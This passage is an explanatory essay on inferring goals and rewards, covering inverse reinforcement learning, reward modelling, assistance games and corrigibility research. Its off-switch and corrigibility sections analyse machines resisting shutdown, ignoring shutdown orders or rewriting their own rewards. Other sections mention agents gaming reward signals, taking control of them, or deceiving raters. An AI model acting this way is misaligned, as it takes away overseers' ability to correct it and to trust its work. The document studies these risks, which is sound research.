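| Cost of one minute | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost of one pound | 0 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of motorway before toll | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Predicted use before toll | 88% | 88% |
| Advantage of motorway after £4 toll | 2 | 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Predicted use after toll | 88% | 50% |

With 10,000 drivers a day, reward A predicts an income of about £35,200 and reward B £20,000. Held-out data from the old roads cannot show which is right, because time and fuel always rose together and both rewards give every trip the same probability. A change in the price of fuel would help distinguish them. If fuel cost 30p a minute, reward A would still predict that 88% of drivers will use the motorway, while reward B would predict 92%. The planner could also try the toll for a month.

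Economists have tested some of their models against experiments. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin studied a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. According to Rawat and Rust, their model, estimated from families who received no payments, accurately predicted how the payments changed other families' behaviour. Lee and colleagues' model of people reading serialised fiction passed a similar test. These results show that inferred rewards can predict the effects of a new policy, but each model depends on assumptions that suited its own case.

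Some comparisons don't require the true reward. Suppose the bus company wants to know whether Zurcher would be better off replacing every engine at 200,000 miles or at 250,000. All the rewards that fit his choices differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't change the difference in value between the two rules. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that the logarithm of each action's probability can replace its reward in such comparisons. If Zurcher replaces 5% of engines at some mileage, the substitute rewards there are −3.0 for replacing an engine and −0.05 for keeping it.

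Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to calculate valid confidence intervals for the answer. Earlier methods gave such intervals for simple reward formulas, but the intervals could be wrong if the formula was wrong. Using neural networks avoids the need to choose a formula, but they smooth the estimates in ways that can bias the result, so the new method adds a correction for this bias. Under their conditions, four times as many recorded histories roughly halve the width of the interval. The interval accounts for limited data, but not for a wrong discount factor or a mistaken model of how people choose.

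### Drivers with different goals

The trial month could also mislead the planner. Suppose half the drivers care only about time, as in reward A, and the other half care only about money, with each pound they spend lowering their reward by 1. The motorway saves each driver in the second group £2, so 88% of them use it too.

| Toll | Drivers who care about time | Drivers who care about money | All drivers | Prediction of reward B |
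|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| £4 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| £8 | 88% | 0.2% | 44% | 12% |

A trial of a £4 toll would seem to confirm reward B, even though reward B describes none of the drivers. If the planner then relied on reward B to set an £8 toll, nearly four times as many people would use the motorway as predicted.

An algorithm could try to sort the drivers into groups, but before the toll the two groups behave identically. Katupilla and Lakshminath found a milder form of this problem in their simulations. Their program sorted two types of expert perfectly. With three types, two of which often moved in the same way, it found the right number of groups but put many demonstrations in the wrong one. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.48 on a different grid.

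Studies of real drivers have mostly averaged over some differences between drivers. Ziebart and colleagues inferred one reward for all their taxi drivers. Google's researchers inferred a separate reward for each region. Each reward predicted routes less well in other regions, so preferences, roads or map errors must vary from place to place. The researchers suggest personalised rewards as a next step.

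### What the records leave out

An inferred reward can reflect only the recorded information. The Pittsburgh features didn't include the weather or the time of day. A driver who avoided a steep street only when it snowed would have seemed inconsistent, and the algorithm would have inferred a mild dislike of similar streets.

People's beliefs are usually unknown too. In professional tennis the goal is unusually clear, since a server wants to win the game. In a 2025 study described by Rawat and Rust, Axel Anderson and colleagues took this reward as known and inferred what servers believed about their chances when serving in different directions. They concluded that mistaken beliefs explained why the servers played less well than they could have. An observer who assumed that the players knew their true chances would have had to invent a preference for certain serves to explain their choices.

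The records also leave out people who never had a choice to make. If many drivers take a short cut through a quiet street, an algorithm will infer that the street is a good route. The residents may disagree, but their wishes don't affect the drivers' reward unless the drivers care about them.

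## Does a general intelligence need to learn its goals?

Google could infer a reward for route planning because millions of drivers had already shown which roads they prefer. A machine that can do almost any job will find no such records for most of them, and nobody will have written a score for them either. Many researchers conclude that it would have to learn its goals from people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

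1. A general agent will meet far more tasks than anyone could write reward functions for.
2. The reward functions that people do write often reward the wrong thing.
3. A general agent must therefore learn from people what they want.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* supports the first premise by noting that Atari games come with a score, whereas answering emails and running a business do not. The goal of such work exists only in the intentions of the person who wants it done. The boat race and the loopholes in coding tests support the second premise, although chess and Go show that a written reward can also work perfectly.

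The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because a single reward might cover a great many tasks. It also matters what the agent is supposed to need its goals for, since an agent could be extremely intelligent while pursuing something nobody wants.

### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising one simple reward in a complicated world could produce most of the abilities we call intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to tell clean forks from dirty ones and persuade small children to make less mess. The main evidence is AlphaZero, which discovered new openings using only the results of its games. Silver and colleagues also suspect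 that the choice of reward matters little, since many different rewards would require similar abilities.

This is a hypothesis, and a Go board is much simpler than a kitchen. But animals show that a capable agent doesn't have to learn its most basic rewards from others, since squirrels, for example, don't learn to be hungry by watching other squirrels.

If the hypothesis is right, a machine can become intelligent without learning its goals from people, but an engineer still has to work out which reward would make it useful. Even the kitchen robot's reward may depend on human judgement, since a footnote suggests measuring cleanliness "as judged by occasional human inspection". Silver and colleagues also allow rewards that come from a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken comment. A robot given such a reward by its designer still has to learn from people what earns it.

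Silver and Richard Sutton went further in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own experience, using rewards measured in the world, such as heart rates, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. For example, a user might say they want to get fitter, and a neural network would combine measurements supplied by people, such as heart rate and hours of sleep, into a reward. The system would learn from the user's feedback how much each measurement matters and adjust the combination.

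Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the plan doesn't solve alignment, because a capable agent could do well on such signals in ways that people would hate. Soares (2015) had already raised a similar worry in *The Value Learning Problem*, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system given any reward signal would behave as intended only until it could take control of that signal.

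Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, questions whether reward is enough to produce general intelligence. People can design reinforcement-learning agents, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. This means that checking abilities one at a time would never end. Someone who shows that reward can train an agent to play chess must then show that it can train an agent to design a chess player, then one to design that designer, and so on. Rewarding the design of agents directly is also difficult. Without a good measure of the agents' quality, the designer would do best by producing simple ones as fast as possible. Alexander doesn't claim that any of this is impossible. The regress would also be a problem for any other proposed route to general intelligence, so it supports uncertainty more than it supports rejecting reward.

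### Goals that a reward cannot express

Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to *Reward is enough* for a different reason. They argued that a single number represents conflicting objectives poorly. Mathematicians have since found goals that no standard reward function can express.

Suppose we want a driver to keep to the same side of the road everywhere, and don't mind which side. "Always left" and "always right" should both be optimal, and switching should be worse. But if both are optimal, left and right must each be a best action at every junction. A driver who switches sides between junctions therefore also takes a best action every time, and earns just as much reward. So no reward that depends only on the present state and action can make switching worse than keeping to one side.

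In 2021 David Abel and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, proved that, for several ways of defining a task, there are tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. They also gave methods for finding a suitable reward when there is one. For example, such a reward can't express the task of always driving on the same side of the road, whether left or right, unless the state records which side the driver used last. If it does, a penalty for switching sides is enough. The designer therefore has to notice that the previous side matters before the reward can express the task.

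*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a result that is harder to avoid by adding memory. It concerns environments where an agent can switch itself off, which earns 0 from then on, or rewrite its reward so that every later step earns more than twice the previous maximum. No single reward can satisfy all five conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed for a machine that accepts correction in every such environment. The paper recommends using several rewards in strict order of priority, so that success at the task can never outweigh a safety rule. People would have to supply that order. The proof assumes that the agent counts the rewritten reward as real. An agent that judged the rewriting by its original reward might have no reason to do it.

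### Learning the reward from feedback

If people can't write the reward function, they might train a model of it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* turned the experiments with pairs of clips into a general research plan. The person only has to judge the results and doesn't need to know which of the agent's actions led to them.

The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, which seems plausible because most people learn to read one another's. It also assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Computer science offers some support for the second assumption. Finding a round trip that visits each of 50 towns exactly once can take an enormous amount of searching, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it.

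Some results are also hard to judge. A person training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read every draft. The paper suggests first using the same method to train simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. These agents would help the person judge the novel faster, and the trained novel-writing agent could then help judge something harder. The paper calls this recursive reward modelling, and leaves open whether errors would grow from one stage to the next. If each of five stages preserved 95% of what the person cared about, and the losses compounded, about 77% would remain.

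In principle, a perfect reward for this plan exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. It rewards the agent only while everything the agent has done so far is acceptable. This is not very helpful in practice, because a person can't give feedback on every possible history, and the reward model has to estimate the rest. Loopholes in that model are perhaps the plan's greatest weakness, according to the paper. Another difficulty is that a robot has to learn never to use poisonous ingredients before it has used any.

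The plan also sets aside the question of whose feedback should count. If only drivers trained the reward model, people who live on a quiet street would be no better off than they were with a reward inferred from driving.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In reward modelling, a person judges the machine's work from outside. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person and the machine as players in the same game.

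A robot can be given one fixed objective, to maximise a person's reward, and left to learn what that reward is. The more obvious way to use inverse reinforcement learning is for the robot to watch the person, infer their reward and adopt it as its own. But a robot that watched people in the morning would then learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn that the person wants coffee and fetch some.

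An assistance game formalises this. Both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the game goes on.

This changes how the person should behave. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what happens when the pot stays on the heat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot starts by assuming that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

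Suppose θ is 0.51.

| The person makes | Value to the person | The robot infers | The robot makes | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.02 | θ is above 0.5, on average 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

The person loses 0.02 on their own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's. The robot has learned a slightly wrong value of θ and acts better because of it. A designer should therefore expect people to depart from expert behaviour when they know a machine is learning from them, but most of the IRL algorithms described so far would treat what they do as expert behaviour.

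### From paperclips to Minecraft

For years these games were too hard to solve except in tiny worlds, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe and everything that might happen. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and no longer had to assume that the person was perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the simulated person began to teach the robot their goals.

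*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, though the assistant can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies typically had about ten possible goals. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions, which the standard algorithm had to learn together. One part of its neural network predicts the plan, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose an action.

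In tests with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%, and the person still needed 241 actions. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. If the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

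This is good evidence that a machine can pursue a goal it has to infer as it works, even when there are too many possible goals to list. However, the goals were all houses, and the assistant had trained on many houses for which the researchers could score the result exactly, by comparing it with a plan block by block. Someone redesigning their life has no plan that a computer could check the result against in this way.

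An assistant that uses language can ask people what they want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that asks a question only if it expects the answer to help more than the question inconveniences the person. Suppose a guest wants a hot drink, with a 60% chance that it is coffee and a 40% chance that it is tea. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question reduces the value by 1. Guessing coffee is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If the chance of coffee is 95%, guessing is worth 9.5, so the assistant should guess. If the guest can exchange a wrong drink for the right one, and the exchange reduces its value by 2, guessing at 60% is worth 6 + 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 9.2, slightly more than asking.

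On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Another language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show how real people would respond. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as the researchers increased the models' reasoning effort.

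### Why a machine might let people switch it off

Stuart Russell, who posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, thinks uncertainty about goals would also make machines safer. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off because, in his words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game*, which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), analyses when a robot would leave its off switch alone.

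A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes the plan has a 75% chance of being worth 40 to the person and a 25% chance of being worth −60. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.75 × 40 = 30 on average, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one. A robot that aims only to help the person would therefore wait and leave the off switch alone.

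The argument weakens as people make more mistakes. The table shows how often the person in this example can decide wrongly before the robot does better by ignoring them.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate above which the robot ignores the person |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 33% |
| 99% | 39 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to tolerate human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm for several models of imperfect people that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. The table also shows that uncertainty may not be enough, and that a machine has less reason to obey someone it has learned a lot about. Less obedience is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a self-driving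 car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A machine that is confident and wrong is much less reassuring. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has and can tell the machine what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine's reward for the −50 outcome is +54. A machine with this bug takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down, because its mistaken reward for the action is higher than its reward for stopping in either case. The bug and the −50 outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the person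 would do better never to turn the machine on.

Carey's alternative is to hard-wire the machine to obey the shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This relies only on a small piece of code that engineers can check, so the machine's beliefs about people don't have to be correct. But it fails if the machine can find a route that avoids the places where the switch works.

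A robot can also be impossible to correct even if it has no bugs. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to stack blocks into one of two shapes. The shape the person wants needs only a block at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL calculates that someone who wanted the other shape would have made this move half the time, so the move only doubles the odds in favour of the right shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability below one-third, it still rates the other as more likely and completes it, and the person had no move that would have prevented this.

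A robot watching a person stack blocks can better infer which of two shapes the person wants if it assumes that the person is trying to teach it. A teacher who wanted the second shape would have put a block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning solves a class of games in one step. Other researchers have worried that it makes a robot more dependent on its assumptions, since people stacking blocks aren't always trying to teach.

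Learning goals is also only one proposed way to make a machine accept correction. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested training agents to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this would require no uncertainty about goals.

### A written reward as evidence

People who write a reward by hand usually know a good deal about what they want, and ignoring them because they left something out would waste that knowledge. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat a written reward as evidence of what the person who wrote it meant.

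An engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She writes a reward that covers dirt, grass and the target, and tests it where there is no other kind of ground. Later the robot comes across lava. Alice's reward doesn't assign lava a sensible value, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight into it.

Inverse reward design asks which true rewards would have led Alice to write what she did. It assumes that she tends to choose a written reward that produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

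P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in those places)

There was no lava in those places, so a penalty for lava would have changed nothing. The robot should consider it just as likely that Alice hates lava as that she doesn't mind it. It would also have some doubt about what the designer of the boat race wanted. If winning and scoring points always went together during the tests, a reward for points is as good evidence for wanting the boat to win as for wanting it to score points.

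The robot then needs a way to account for this uncertainty when it acts. Suppose a detour around the lava gives a reward of −4, and crossing the lava could give −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The average for crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, here the detour. In their simulations the robot usually avoided lava even when Alice had forgotten that it existed and the robot had no sensor that could identify it. It did less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the reward from behaviour planned using those labels, which made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

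The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Asking Alice would be better, and the method at least identifies what to ask her about. The method also requires the robot to know where Alice tested her reward and how she tends to make mistakes.

### What nobody can learn from scratch

Assistance games and inverse reward design both begin with a rule that connects what people do with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the machine can't learn this rule from behaviour alone. *The Veto Variable* makes the same point about the off-switch argument, where the engineers decide to treat a person's order as good evidence of their wishes.

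In a discussion of his *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Stuart Armstrong gave the example of someone who says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. A machine whose rule for inferring preferences assumes that people are always rational will conclude that this person enjoys being threatened. Armstrong feared that a machine might even exploit such a rule by forcing people to express wishes that are easy to satisfy.

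Paul Christiano replied that a sensibly built machine would have no reason to do this, because it would treat people's preferences as fixed before it acted. Another participant, jessicata, gave an example. A machine assigns a 40% chance to a person liking heroin, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance to their disliking it, which would make it worth −5. It expects the person to report their true preference 80% of the time, with or without a dose. Giving the heroin is worth −1 on average and provides no extra information, so the machine doesn't give it. If it did, the person might become addicted and say that they want more, and the machine would then believe them. The machine wouldn't have planned this, but its model of people would still be wrong.

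Understanding what people want also doesn't make a machine act on it. Soares compares this to people using contraceptives even though they understand that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction. A machine could likewise understand exactly what its designers intended and have no reason to do it. In an assistance game, the designers prevent this by giving the robot the objective of maximising the person's reward. The robot learns what the person wants, such as coffee, but it doesn't learn that objective.

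A machine that learns its values from labelled examples may also have a reason to stop learning. Soares imagines one that has seen happy people labelled as good and has concluded that anything smiling and human-shaped is valuable, so mechanical dolls would satisfy it. If it predicts that more examples would change its values and lead to fewer dolls, its present values give it a reason to avoid those examples. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, has a reason to accept new information because it already aims to maximise a reward it doesn't fully know.

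Even a goal that people give in full may need interpretation later. Suppose programmers tell a machine to make diamond, and define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four others. If the machine later adopts a theory of physics that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms in its model of the world and become indifferent to almost everything. To avoid this, it would have to work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon.

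### Goals that people make up

Intelligent beings also invent goals. Gareth Wild set himself the challenge of parking in every space of a supermarket car park, though nobody had asked him to or shown him how. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied this ability in *Goals as reward-producing programs* by showing people a virtual model of a child's bedroom full of toys and asking them to make up a game for one player.

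"Goals as Reward-Producing Programs" presents 98 games, each translated into a short program that scores what the player does. One program might give a point for each ball that bounces off the wall and lands in the bin. Many of these rewards depend on the order of events, so they would fit the standard model only if the state recorded earlier events, such as what the ball had already hit.

The games combined familiar parts in new ways. The five most common structures made up almost half of all the structures in the programs, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also relied on common sense, since they threw balls and stacked blocks but never tried to stack balls.

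Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games by recombining and altering programs, keeping those that score well on a learned measure of how human they seem. When a generated game was of the same general type as one a person had invented, human judges rated it much like the games people had made. They rated the model's more unusual games lower on average, and some of these were pointless overall even though their parts were sensible.

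A machine can therefore produce plausible goals that no person gave it or demonstrated, at least for games in a bedroom full of toys. The system learned what a good game is like from 98 human examples, and it wrote its own games in a language the researchers designed. This ability is useful to an agent that has to choose what to practise, but it doesn't help an assistant find out what somebody else wants, which is what the original argument was about.

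### How language models get their objectives

Language models are the most general AI systems so far, and their developers both specify goals for them and have them learn goals. A model first learns to predict human writing, which contains much evidence about what people want. It then learns to imitate examples of good answers. After that, developers typically train it with reinforcement learning, using reward models to score qualities such as helpfulness and automatic graders to score work such as code.

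Developers also write principles in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, and both companies use these documents in training. Another model can compare answers with such principles and supply feedback in place of a person. The operator of a service then adds its own instructions, and the user makes a specific request.

This weakens the first premise of the argument for learning goals. People who ask a model to tidy up a spreadsheet state the goal in a sentence rather than writing a reward function, and they could do the same for many other tasks. But the sentence is enough only because the model has already learned from people nearly everything the user leaves out, such as what "tidy" usually means and that it shouldn't delete the figures.

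The combination has weaknesses that assistance games might avoid. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that human raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception. Training also usually compares single replies, so it gives a model little reward for asking a question that would lead to a better answer later. This may help explain why the reasoning models in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests asked so few questions.

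Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a game where a simulated person has a task in mind and the assistant has to discover it through conversation. A separate model, given the task, would score the result at the end, so the assistant would get no reward for fooling the simulated person. The assistant would learn each goal from the conversation, but somebody would still have to write the list of tasks and decide how to score the results.
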